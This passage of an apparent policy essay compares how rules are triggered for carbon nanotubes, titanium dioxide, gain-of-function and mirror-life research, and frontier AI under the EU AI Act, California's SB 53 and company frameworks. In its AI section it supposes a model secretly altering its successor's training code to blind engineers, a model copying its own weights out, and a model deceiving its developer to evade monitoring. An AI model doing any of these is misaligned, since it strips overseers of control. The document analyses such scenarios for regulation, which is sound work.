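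Later experiments made the critical lengths more precise. *Carbon Nanotubes and Other Engineered Nanoparticles Induced Pathophysiology on Mesothelial Cells*, a review from 2018, reports that fibres get stuck from a length of about 5 micrometres, and that macrophages fail to enclose them from about 10. Both lengths are far above the nanoscale. A fibre must also be thin to get deep into the lungs, but it need not be thinner than 100 nanometres.

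The Edinburgh team found inflammation after a week, not cancer, and described their work as a pilot study. Stronger evidence came from mice bred to be prone to tumours. Japanese researchers injected groups of 20 of these mice with 3, 30 or 300 micrograms of nanotubes and watched them for a year (*Dose-dependent mesothelioma induction by intraperitoneal administration of multi-wall carbon nanotubes*, 2012). Mesotheliomas killed 4 mice at the lowest dose and 17 at the middle dose. At the highest dose, 19 mice developed mesotheliomas, though five of them had small tumours and died of something else.

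Injection bypasses the lungs, so these experiments show what long nanotubes can do at the injection site but provide little evidence of how many inhaled nanotubes would reach it. When the first results came out, Chemistry World's *Mouse study confirms long straight nanofibres could pose a health risk* reported that nobody yet knew whether breathing in nanotubes at typical levels could harm workers.

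### Did the law follow the science?

The EU now classifies some carbon tubes as hazardous based on their length and thickness, whether or not they count as nanomaterials. In 2014 the International Agency for Research on Cancer classed a single type of long, stiff nanotube as possibly carcinogenic to humans, and found too little evidence to classify the others. In 2022 ECHA's risk committee recommended a stricter classification for carbon tubes that are at least 5 micrometres long, at least three times as long as they are wide, and between 30 nanometres and 3 micrometres thick, and the European Commission adopted it. These limits closely resemble the ones that inspectors have long used to count asbestos fibres in air. They include tubes up to thirty times as thick as the limit for nanomaterials and leave out the thinnest tubes, which tend to tangle.

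The general definition did not change in the same way. FASI's *Nanomaterials, EU Commission provides a new definition* lists the conditions in the 2022 version. One condition mentions rods, fibres and tubes, but it is meant to include objects less than 1 nanometre thick, which would otherwise fall below the size range. A tube's stiffness and durability still don't affect whether it meets the definition, and neither does a length of 5 micrometres.

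Size is easier to defend as a trigger than it looks, because the definition and the cancer classification serve different purposes. The definition determines which materials companies must describe, and under REACH the description includes shape. Regulators can then use that information to apply the narrower test for fibres. However, the definition misses thick fibres, and it burdens the makers of many compact particles that are probably harmless.

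### Titanium dioxide in food

Scientists have not agreed on how titanium dioxide might harm people. Manufacturers have used it for decades, under the code E171, to whiten sweets, sauces and chewing gum. In 2016 the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) found no clear reason for concern but asked for more data. By 2021 EFSA had new studies and new guidance on assessing small particles, and it concluded that the additive was no longer safe.

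EFSA found that the body absorbs very little E171 but can accumulate it, and that titanium dioxide particles can break DNA strands and damage chromosomes. Several mechanisms might be responsible, and EFSA could not tell how much each contributed or identify a particle size below which the damage occurs. It therefore could not rule out genotoxicity (damage to genetic material) or set a safe daily intake, though it did not find that E171 causes cancer. France had already suspended the additive in 2020, and the EU banned it in food in 2022, with a six-month transition period. Medicines may still contain it.

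Other authorities looked at much the same evidence and kept the additive legal, including Health Canada and the Australian and New Zealand regulator in 2022. A joint expert committee of the World Health Organization and the UN's food agency decided in 2023 that intake needed no numerical limit, and Britain's Committee on Toxicity concluded in 2024 that titanium dioxide in food was unlikely to pose a health risk. One of their main objections was that many of the worrying studies used pure nanoparticles, or dispersed the particles in liquid in a way that does not happen in food.

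EFSA and Health Canada disagree partly about the studies and partly about who has the burden of proof. EFSA asked whether it could rule out damage to DNA, while Health Canada looked for conclusive evidence of a concern and found none. EFSA's approach is reasonable for a product whose only benefit is to make sweets whiter, but it would be hard to apply to everything people eat. A ban in medicines would cost more, because manufacturers would have to reformulate and retest thousands of drugs.

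The nanomaterial definition played little part in EFSA's assessment of E171. According to EFSA, less than half of the additive's particles are under 100 nanometres wide, so E171 falls outside the definition. EFSA examined the small particles anyway, because they could do damage even as a minority. A 50% threshold may be convenient for deciding which products to label, but it would have been a poor reason to leave the small particles unexamined.

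### Titanium dioxide dust in the courts

A separate dispute concerned inhaling the pigment as dust. In 2016 ANSES proposed that the EU classify titanium dioxide as a presumed carcinogen when inhaled. ECHA's risk committee preferred a weaker category, "suspected", and the European Commission adopted this in 2019 for powders in which at least 1% of the particles were 10 micrometres wide or less. This trigger also depended on size, but its limit was a hundred times the one for nanomaterials. Particles of roughly 10 micrometres or less can travel past the nose and throat.

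The proposed pathway was lung overload, in which dust accumulates faster than the lungs can clear it, the lungs become inflamed, and tumours may follow. Rats in one important study had inhaled so much dust that this might have happened to them. If overload is extreme, the tumours may be little guide to what happens at lower doses, so the committee had to check how much dust the rats' lungs had held.

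The committee calculated how full the rats' lungs were by dividing the mass of the dust by its density to get a volume. *The General Court annuls the Commission Delegated Regulation of 2019* (2022), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, explains that the committee used the density of separate particles, although particles this small clump together with gaps between them. If a clump is half as dense as a single particle, the same mass takes up twice the space. The rats' lungs could therefore have been much fuller than the committee calculated. Manufacturers and users of the pigment had sued, and in November 2022 the General Court annulled the classification.

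France and the European Commission appealed. In February 2025 Tamara Ćapeta, an Advocate General, advised the higher court to rule in their favour. She thought the lower court's judges had replaced the committee's scientific judgement with their own, and wrote that courts "are not scientists and cannot become scientists" (Kila, 2025, *Titanium Dioxide*).

The higher court agreed with her about this but still upheld the annulment on 1 August 2025. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice upholds the annulment of the classification of titanium* (2025), choosing the right density was not the General Court's role, but the committee had failed to take account of all the relevant factors. Kila, a lawyer at a firm that advises industry, adds that nothing in the committee's opinion showed that it had properly considered the clumping when it chose a value. The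 committee could use its judgement because the science was uncertain, but it still had to show how it had done so.

In *EU court overturns titanium dioxide classification*, the consumer group foodwatch called the ruling contradictory and feared that it would encourage industry to challenge other classifications. It may well do so, but an agency can meet the court's standard by explaining its calculation, even if the science remains unsettled.

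### What counts as an intrinsic property?

The General Court had a second reason for annulling the classification, which matters more for rules based on size. EU law allows officials to classify a substance as a carcinogen only if it has an "intrinsic property" to cause cancer. The law does not define the term, and the judges took it to mean the properties that a substance has "in and of itself". Titanium dioxide did not qualify, because the danger came only from particles of a certain form and size, in a certain quantity, and only when they overloaded the lungs. The committee had said that this was not intrinsic toxicity "in a classical sense".

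Ćapeta disagreed. Bergeson and Hutton (2025), in *EU Advocate General Recommends Overturning Decision Annulling Harmonized Classification and Labeling*, quote her view that the concept "must be interpreted broadly". She reads it as including dangers that come from a substance's form or physical state, even if they appear only at high levels of exposure. Otherwise the law would not protect people from some hazards.

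The General Court's point about quantity is weak, because every toxic effect depends on the dose. Its better argument is that lung overload has little to do with titanium dioxide in particular. Many dusts that barely dissolve could inflame the lungs if someone inhaled enough of them, so a cancer warning on titanium dioxide alone would suggest that it differs from those other dusts, which may not be true.

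But the General Court's reading, if applied strictly, could also exclude fibres. Donaldson and colleagues think a fibre's geometry matters more than its chemistry, and carbon is not long and stiff "in and of itself". A defender of the nanotube classification can answer that length and stiffness are properties of the tubes named in the law, whereas overload depends on how much dust is in the lung. The General Court accepted that officials may consider the form and size of particles if properties specific to the substance are decisive, but it is unclear whether a nanotube's shape would be such a property.

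The appeal did not settle what "intrinsic" means, because the higher court found enough reason to uphold the annulment without examining the question. The Dutch institute RIVM (2025) notes that the dispute remains open. A simpler remedy for overload is to limit how much dust of any kind workers may breathe. Germany already has such a limit, and it applies to titanium dioxide whether or not the pigment is a carcinogen.

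## How have rules for pathogen research dealt with results no one can predict?

Biologists who alter a virus usually can't measure the property that worries regulators, such as how easily the new virus spreads, until they have made it. By then the hazard exists, whereas a company can measure its carbon nanotubes before it sells them.

The ways such a virus could cause harm are well known. A laboratory worker could catch it without noticing and pass it on, or someone could use the virus or the published results as a weapon. CFCs were the opposite case, because chemists knew the properties of the gases but not their effects. Rules for pathogen research therefore rely on forecasts of what an experiment will produce.

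Most of the argument is about "gain-of-function" research. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025), the term in its broadest sense covers any genetic change that gives an organism a new or stronger ability. Much of this work is harmless, and the dispute concerns the small part that could make a pathogen more contagious or deadlier. Supporters hope to learn which natural viruses are close to causing a pandemic, so that vaccines can be ready. Critics doubt that the work has helped much with vaccines and think researchers could learn nearly as much with safer methods.

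### Agents, experiments and expected results

The simplest trigger for regulation is a list of dangerous agents. Since 2002, US law has required anyone who possesses a "select agent", such as the Ebola virus, to register with the government, regardless of who funds the work. In 2023 the register listed 226 organisations and 8,599 people. An inspector only has to know which agents a laboratory has. But officials can list only the agents they know about, so they could not have listed the virus that causes MERS, a severe respiratory disease, before it was identified in 2012.

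A second approach is to list types of experiment. In *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), a US National Academies committee chaired by the geneticist Gerald Fink named seven kinds of "experiments of concern", including any that would make a pathogen more transmissible or help it to resist treatment. The list also covers unknown agents. However, most of the seven specify a change in a pathogen and not the level it reaches, so they may include an experiment that makes a virus spread twice as well even if it still hardly spreads at all.

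The third trigger is the expected properties of the result, such as whether the new virus could spread widely among people and make them seriously ill. This trigger is closest to what regulators care about but the hardest to apply, because reviewers have to judge a virus that doesn't exist yet.

Suppose a team wants to alter an obscure bat virus for reasons unrelated to how it spreads. Most experts expect no effect on its spread, but one thinks there is a small chance that the altered virus would begin to pass between people. An agent list would not cover this project because the virus is not on it. A list of experiment types probably would not cover it either, unless reviewers count unintended effects. Under the third trigger, whether the project is covered depends on how seriously reviewers take the one worried expert.

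US officials have used all three triggers, often in combination:

| Policy | What it covers | Who decides | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Academies report, 2004 | Seven types of experiment, with any agent | Committees at research institutions, guided by a national board | Review before the work starts (advice only) |
| Dual-use policy, 2012 | Seven types of experiment, with any of 15 agents and toxins | The funding agency, later joined by the institution | A plan to reduce the risk, or no funding |
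| Funding pause, 2014 | Work expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals | The funding agency | No new federal money without an exception |
| Review framework, 2017 | Work expected to create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen | The funding agency, after review by its department | Funding, funding with conditions, or refusal |
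| Combined policy, 2024 | Nine types of outcome with listed agents, and any work expected to produce an enhanced pandemic pathogen | The institution and the agency, plus the department for pandemic pathogens | Review and a plan to reduce the risk |
| Policy of July 2026 | Seven types of outcome, with any harmful agent, if the consequences could be serious | The institution and the agency, advised by an independent body | No federal money for "dangerous" work |

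"Dual-use" research has a legitimate purpose but could also help someone do harm. In 2012, the US government issued a policy on such research during a dispute over two studies of H5N1 bird flu funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. The policy covered a project only if it involved both an agent and a type of experiment on the policy's lists. This made the policy easy to administer but left large gaps. The list of agents did not include the SARS virus, which had killed nearly 800 people in 2003.

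### The funding pause of 2014

In 2014 two US government laboratories had accidents, one with anthrax and the other with bird flu. That October the U.S. Government (2014) stopped new funding for projects that "may be reasonably anticipated" to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more transmissible between them through the air. Scientists could still study natural strains unless they expected the tests to have this effect. An agency head could grant an exception for work urgently needed to protect public health or national security.

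In answers to frequently asked questions that November, the U.S. Government (2014) explained that, for projects already under way, the pause was mandatory only for researchers working under contract. It asked those with grants to stop voluntarily. NIH had initially identified 18 projects that the pause might cover, and was still discussing the details with each team to find out whether it did.

Officials meant to have a new policy within a year, but took more than three. When the pause ended in December 2017, NIH's director, Francis Collins, said that 21 studies had been paused and that 10 of them had received funding through exemptions (Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*). Almost half the studies received exemptions, so probably either the original criteria for pausing research were too broad or officials were lenient in applying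 a test that was supposed to be strict.

The economic case for waiting depends on learning something in the meantime. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014) applauded the pause in *Moratorium on Research Intended to Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* and wanted officials to use it to estimate the risks properly. They roughly calculated that each year of work on such a flu virus in one laboratory would cause an expected 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths. Ron Fouchier, a Dutch virologist who had led one of the two H5N1 studies, replied that an outbreak from his laboratory's work should happen less than once in 33 billion years.

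When experts disagree by this much, an average of their figures is of little use. The government's advisory board on biosecurity commissioned a risk-benefit assessment that ran to 1,000 pages, but nobody had collected some of the data it needed. The United States still has no single register of laboratory accidents. In 2016, the board concluded that only a small part of gain-of-function research needed extra oversight. It recommended that officials identify this research by considering the properties of the final pathogen, not just whether it had gained a function.

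### The review framework of 2017

The US Department of Health and Human Services, NIH's parent department, adopted this approach in December 2017. Its framework covered research expected to create, transfer or use an "enhanced potential pandemic pathogen", roughly a pathogen made more transmissible or virulent that could spread uncontrollably among people and make many of them seriously ill. A panel of officials from different fields would review each proposal before the agency funded it. The panel would apply eight criteria, according to CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*, including that the potential benefits justified the risks and that the team could respond quickly to an accident.

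Another criterion was that no safer method could answer the same question equally well. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who co-wrote the 2014 estimate, pointed out that researchers choose the question. If they ask whether one particular natural strain could easily evolve to spread between mammals, only a dangerous experiment can answer it, so the criterion is always met. He thought the answer was of little use because every natural strain is different. This is a good objection, and the criterion would be stronger if reviewers asked whether a safer study could bring the same benefit to public health.

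Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, complained that the framework did not clearly require the benefits to exceed the risks. But Samuel Stanley, who chaired the advisory board, argued that dangerous strains will emerge naturally whether or not anyone studies them. Fouchier was pleased and planned to resubmit proposals that the pause had stopped. Collins told reporters that the new policy was not a particularly significant change.

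It is hard to say how well the framework worked. According to the Congressional Research Service, no other department set up such a process, and the government did not reveal how many projects, if any, researchers withdrew after officials referred them for review.

A study of bat coronaviruses in Wuhan, China, shows how the forecast could go wrong. NIH had funded it through a New York organisation called EcoHealth Alliance and decided that neither the pause nor the 2017 framework applied. In 2021 Lawrence Tabak, then NIH's second-in-command, told Congress that one altered virus had made mice sicker than the original virus did. Tabak described this as an unexpected result and not something the researchers had set out to achieve. (The viruses were too distantly related to the one that causes COVID-19 to have started the pandemic.)

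NIH had prepared for a surprise by adding a condition to the grant that required the team to stop and report if an altered virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. Tabak said EcoHealth had not reported the mouse result promptly, which EcoHealth disputed. A condition like this doesn't need a forecast because it applies to what the researchers measure. It can limit what they do next, but it can't prevent them from creating the virus, so it can supplement a forecast but not replace one.

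### What does "reasonably anticipated" mean?

Whether the pause or the framework applied to a project depended on which results were "reasonably anticipated", but in 2023 the US Government Accountability Office found that the department had not explained what the phrase meant. Two institutions could therefore disagree about whether to send the same proposal for review.

The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) defines a reasonably anticipated result as one that people with relevant scientific expertise would generally expect with "a non-trivial likelihood". They don't need to be confident that it will happen, but the definition excludes results that they consider "technically possible, but highly unlikely".

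This gives reviewers something to discuss, although "non-trivial" has no numerical definition. More seriously, the test considers how likely a result is separately from how bad it would be. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that an experiment produces a virus able to cause a pandemic, and a further 1 in 1,000 chance that this virus escapes and kills ten million people. The expected toll is ten deaths, which is a lot for one experiment. Yet experts could reasonably call the first chance highly unlikely, and then nobody would have to review the project.

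Without the exclusion, however, the rule would cover nearly all of microbiology, because almost any alteration of a pathogen could conceivably make it worse. Neil Manson found this problem in precautionary rules triggered by mere possibility. A better test might lower the required likelihood for viruses that are already close to causing a pandemic, because a small mistake with one of them would matter more.

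The 2024 policy also combined the three kinds of trigger more carefully than its predecessors:

- **Category 1** kept a list of agents, much longer than the 15 of 2012, and added nine types of outcome. A project also had to produce something that people could misuse with little or no modification.
- **Category 2** covered any pathogen, listed or not, if scientists could reasonably anticipate that the work would turn it into a serious pandemic threat. These projects needed approval at a higher level.

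The first category covers known dangers with little effort, and the second covers dangerous results from agents that nobody thought to list. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reports that the rules would cover more studies than before but were narrower than a proposal from the previous year. Lipsitch, usually a critic, gave the policy an A minus. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) report that he found it much clearer than the old guidance but was disappointed that the public would not receive detailed information about risky projects.

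### The ban on "dangerous" research

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order directing officials to replace it within 120 days and suspend federally funded work that might count as "dangerous gain-of-function research". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, the order defined this as research on an infectious agent or toxin that could cause disease by making it more harmful or more transmissible. It also listed the types of outcome covered, which were similar to those in earlier policies.

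Lipsitch cautiously supported the order. Other experts found it vague and worried that it would stop useful, low-risk studies, as the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported. These worries were reasonable. NIH suspended 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, and later several more, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of an article in *Science*. Other suspended projects involved antibodies and did not use pathogens directly. Tuberculosis is a terrible disease, but it spreads slowly and antibiotics can treat it, so it is unlikely to cause a sudden pandemic. The 2024 policy had specifically left the tuberculosis bacterium off its list of agents.

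The replacement came in July 2026, more than ten months late. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) drops the list of agents and applies to anything from a virus to a fungus that can harm people, animals, plants or materials. Research is "dangerous" if it meets two conditions. First, it "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" at least one of seven outcomes, such as greater transmissibility, resistance to treatment or a wider range of hosts. Second, it could have "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge of patients that overwhelms hospitals, or heavy losses in farming.

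The government will not fund research that meets both conditions. If a project only "could potentially" meet them, an independent body must review it first and should normally give its recommendation within 90 days. The policy also bars federal money for life sciences research in "countries of concern".

ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a summary from the federal office for health emergencies, presents this as a single clear standard that replaces several subjective ones. That is hard to accept, because the policy does not define "substantial risk", the term that separates banned work from work that needs a review. It does define "has the potential", but in almost the same words as the 2024 definition of "reasonably anticipated". Officials have therefore kept the old forecast and added a second, with a much heavier penalty for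 getting it wrong.

Taken literally, the seven outcomes also cover a lot of routine work. Resistance to treatment is on the list, for example, and companies that develop antibiotics have to find out how quickly bacteria become resistant to them. Only the second condition keeps such studies eligible for federal money, and it requires a judgement about society as a whole. In a footnote, the government says reviewers should weigh any contribution to new medicines against the possible damage. Including this risk-benefit assessment in the ban is sensible, but it means scientists can't tell from the definition alone what the government will refuse to fund.

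Lipsitch said the policy could turn out anywhere "from too permissive to too restrictive" (Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, thought the government intended to discourage all kinds of research on infectious disease. She also made the basic objection to any such rule, that researchers do experiments because they often can't predict the results. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology argues that the United States should invest in safer facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful work.

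The government uses the word "achieves" to cover unpredictable results. If a project unexpectedly turns out to be dangerous, the researchers must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. If they fail to recognise or report the danger, they can lose their funding and be barred from federal life sciences money for up to five years. A duty to stop and report is a good idea, and the Wuhan study suggests that it is needed. But a scientist can honestly fail to recognise a surprise, and such a heavy penalty may lead cautious teams to avoid whole areas of research, including some where nobody expects danger.

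The independent review body is a clear improvement because, under the older policies, the agency that wanted to fund a project also had a large say in judging whether it was safe. The new body can also audit up to a quarter of the projects that researchers have declared harmless each year, which will show officials how accurate the forecasts are. Officials were supposed to set up the body by October 2026 and issue detailed guidance by mid-November. The suspensions of 2025 remain in force until both are in place.

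### Mirror life

The July 2026 policy also bars federal funding for mirror bacteria, which nobody has ever made. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right glove. Life on Earth uses almost entirely left-handed amino acids to build proteins and right-handed sugars to build DNA. In a mirror bacterium, all of this would be reversed. Chemists can already make individual mirror-image molecules, and some are promising as medicines because the body breaks them down slowly.

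In December 2024, Kate Adamala and 37 other scientists called for nobody to create mirror bacteria, in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, an article in *Science* with a technical report of about 300 pages. Several of them, including Adamala, had previously worked towards mirror cells themselves. They thought a mirror bacterium was at least ten years away, and argued as follows:

1. Immune systems recognise and destroy microbes largely through molecules that fit together by shape. They might fail to detect a mirror bacterium, or to break it down if they did.
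2. The viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check would mostly be unable to infect or digest it.
3. Some nutrients have no left- or right-handed form, so a mirror bacterium could probably find food outside the laboratory.
4. It might therefore spread through people, animals, plants and soil, and nobody would be able to remove it.

The case against mirror bacteria resembles the case against persistent chemicals, since little in nature could break down a mirror bacterium. Unlike a chemical, though, the bacterium could also reproduce. Adamala and colleagues also describe how it could cause illness and death. But the evidence for each step comes from separate molecules and ordinary bacteria, because no one can test the whole argument without making the organism.

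Some scientists consider a ban premature, 虎嗅网 reports. Nobody is close to building the organism, and the third step of the argument is open to doubt, because most of the food available to bacteria has the wrong handedness for a mirror cell, which might grow too slowly to compete. Some also worry that restrictions will spread to harmless research. The Chinese biochemist Ting Zhu, who makes mirror-image enzymes, has defended continued work on the molecules. Adamala and colleagues do not want to stop that work either, and ask only that nobody try to build a living mirror organism.

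The economic argument for waiting applies unusually well here, because chemists can make most of the useful mirror molecules without a mirror cell, so a ban would probably give up few benefits. In the earlier product example, waiting for a conclusive study was better if the chance of harm was above 7%. If the product's benefits were a tenth as large, that threshold would fall to about 0.7%. Scientists can also learn more during the delay, for example by studying how immune systems respond to separate mirror molecules. The 2024 article leaves room for a change of position if strong evidence shows that mirror organisms are not exceptionally dangerous.

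In 2025 scientists met in Paris and Manchester to discuss the risks and where to draw the line between useful mirror chemistry and work that comes too close to creating a living mirror cell. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror organisms. The U.S. government added the creation of mirror organisms to its policy's list of dangerous outcomes in a footnote. This is the clearest rule in the policy, because a team that sets out to build a mirror organism knows in advance what it is making. But the ban applies only to federal funding, and when the policy came out no country had passed a law against making mirror life.

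## Which properties of AI systems now trigger duties?

AI developers choose the training data and the amount of computation, but unlike a team building a mirror bacterium, they usually have to test what they've made to find out what it can do. Most binding AI laws therefore base their first trigger on things a company knows early, such as computation and revenue. Self-improvement and autonomy matter later, when companies check the models that meet this trigger for dangers. Only some proposed laws would ban a model because it can improve itself or other models.

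### Computation in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act places its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on those with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It presumes that a model has them if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. Ten thousand chips, each performing a thousand trillion operations a second, would reach that threshold in less than 12 days.

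The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It must then test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. It can argue that its model does not belong in this group despite crossing the threshold, but the duties continue unless the Commission agrees.

The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, using the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. These include the model's size, its training data, the kinds of input and output it handles, its benchmark results and how many people use it. One criterion includes the model's level of autonomy, its ability to learn new tasks and the tools it can use. Autonomy can therefore help to bring a smaller model under the rules, but no particular degree of autonomy does so automatically. Apart from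 computation, the annex sets a firm number only for reach. The Act presumes a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered businesses in the EU can use the model.

### From a property to a pathway

The AI Act does not explain in detail how to assess a systemic risk. Companies can follow the European Commission's voluntary code of practice, which lists capabilities to treat as potential sources of risk. These include a model's ability to operate autonomously, replicate or improve itself, automate AI research and development, and evade human oversight. The list also includes ordinary features, such as handling images and using software tools, so a listed capability warrants further questions but is not necessarily dangerous.

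Companies that sign the code must also analyse four risks, whatever their tests show about the model: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. Loss of control means that people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". According to the code, this might happen through, for example, self-improvement or the autonomous creation of other AI models.

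Suppose a company trains a model with 3 × 10^25 operations and discovers that it can design and run small machine-learning experiments overnight. Under the code, the company would proceed roughly as follows:

1. **Risk source.** The company notes that the model can automate some AI research.
2. **Scenario (Measure 2.2).** It describes how this might lead to a loss of control. For example, engineers might ask the model to tidy up the training software for its successor, and the model might make a change that stops them from seeing some of what the successor does.
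3. **Tests.** Evaluators check whether the model can write such a change and get it past a reviewer. They also run open-ended tests to look for behaviour that nobody expected.
4. **Pathway (Measure 3.3).** The company connects the steps from the risk source to the harm, then estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a word such as "moderate" instead of a number.
5. **Tiers (Measure 4.1).** It defines measurable levels of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached, and decides what safeguards each level requires. One tier might be a day's research without help, and the next a month's.
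6. **Decision.** If the risk is unacceptable after allowing for a safety margin, the company must add safeguards or hold the model back.

These duties don't require a demonstrated path to harm, because the first duty is to look for one. Hermann Stamm used much the same reasoning to defend a broad definition of nanomaterials. But the final decision depends heavily on the pathways the company can imagine. A careful company following the same steps with CFCs in the 1930s would have described leaks and poisonings, found the gases safe on both counts, and put them on sale. Open-ended tests and safety margins reduce this problem but can't remove it.

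Unlike in chemical law, companies also write the tiers themselves. Every manufacturer in the EU must use the same half-life limits for persistent chemicals, but no comparable figure exists for self-improvement. In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit the European code and California's law. The framework contains tiers for the code's four compulsory risks, including loss of control, but a competitor could define its tiers differently.

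The timing of the full assessment is also a difficulty, because a company must complete it before putting a model on the market but can rely on lighter tests during development. A company could use a model to help build its successor for months before selling access to either. The code partly addresses this. The company must report how it has used the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, and it should stop development if the risk is unacceptable.

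### State laws and models used inside companies

California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, deals with internal use more directly. *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), an analysis of the bill for state legislators, describes SB 53 as a "very light-touch approach" that is based on transparency and is much narrower than a bill the governor vetoed in 2024.

The law applies to developers that use more than 10^26 operations to train a model, ten times the European threshold. Most of the duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework that explains how they identify and manage "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also follow one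 of a few routes:

- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- The model carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

California's law starts with the properties of the model and the company, but the legislature has also outlined pathways to harm. The third pathway is barely described, because the law doesn't specify what the model does after it escapes control.

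Large developers must also explain how they manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally, including the risk that a model will get around oversight. They normally send a summary of any assessment of these risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months. As in Europe, they choose their own capability thresholds. The law sets no level of self-improvement that triggers a duty.

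SB 53's duty to report incidents is narrow. Suppose a model copies its own weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, to an outside server without deceiving anyone, and nobody is hurt. The developer probably does not have to report this, because the categories for stolen weights and for loss of control both require death or injury. If the model had deceived the developer to get around monitoring, the developer would have to report it within 15 days, but only if the deception showed that catastrophic risk had materially increased. The European code treats a model copying itself out as a serious cybersecurity breach, which the developer should report within five days even if nobody is injured.

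New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, closely follows the Californian law but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois's SB 315 also starts in 2027 and will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. Neither state has banned a model for being able to improve itself.

Lawmakers often reuse one another's legal definitions, as Aspen Digital's *Defining Technologies of our Time* (2026) points out, which helps explain why these laws resemble each other. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the figure of 10^26 operations to trigger companies' duty to report to the government. A number that suits one duty may not suit another, as the proposals in Congress illustrate.

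### How companies measure self-improvement

The laws leave capability thresholds to the companies. For AI R&D automation, the companies use two kinds of measure. One compares a model with human researchers, and the other compares the current pace of AI progress with the pace in an earlier period.

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, rates a model "High" for self-improvement if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It rates a model "Critical" if the model amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if OpenAI can produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keep that up for several months.

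OpenAI promises not to deploy a model it rates High until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. For a model it rates Critical, it must also have safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that in November 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for self-improvement. GPT-6.2 Sol, which OpenAI launched the same day, fell below that level.

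OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report for both models, follows the same order as the European code. It first reports evaluations of self-improvement capability and later, in the part on safeguards, analyzes how that capability could cause harm.

*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that the second test for a Critical rating would take effect too late. At five times the 2024 pace, OpenAI would make almost three years of progress in seven months before it had to act. The article also criticizes OpenAI for not defining a "generation" of models or saying how many months "several" is.

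These are fair criticisms of that test. The other test could apply earlier, but people may disagree even more about whether an AI system is a superhuman scientist. The article suggests halting development when an independent body finds that a model has an even chance of completing tasks that would take a skilled person two months. This limit would be easier to check, and it would also stop work on a model that was very good at long tasks in general, even if the model had done little to speed up AI research.

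Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework makes a similar distinction. In the September 2025 version, a model reaches the first level if people have used it to speed up AI progress substantially compared with historical rates. It reaches the second if it can fully automate the work of any Google team working to improve AI, at roughly the same cost. The main consequence is stronger protection against theft, which makes sense if the worry is that someone else will use the model to build powerful AI carelessly.

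In 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set its lower threshold at a model that could do the whole job of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. If a model reached it, Anthropic had to identify the main risks from the model pursuing goals of its own and explain how it had reduced them. The higher threshold was two years of progress in a single year, measured against the average pace from 2018 to 2024. In 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy to cover AI that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams, in AI and in other sensitive fields.

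The difference between a twofold and a fivefold threshold now matters in practice. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development.

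This is far short of a fivefold increase but looks very close to a twofold one. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because METR and the two companies used different baseline years and measured progress differently. If progress was already unusually fast in the baseline years, a doubling represents a faster pace than it otherwise would. A company that promises to act when progress is "twice as fast as normal" therefore has to specify which years it counts as normal.

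### Why autonomy rarely triggers a duty by itself

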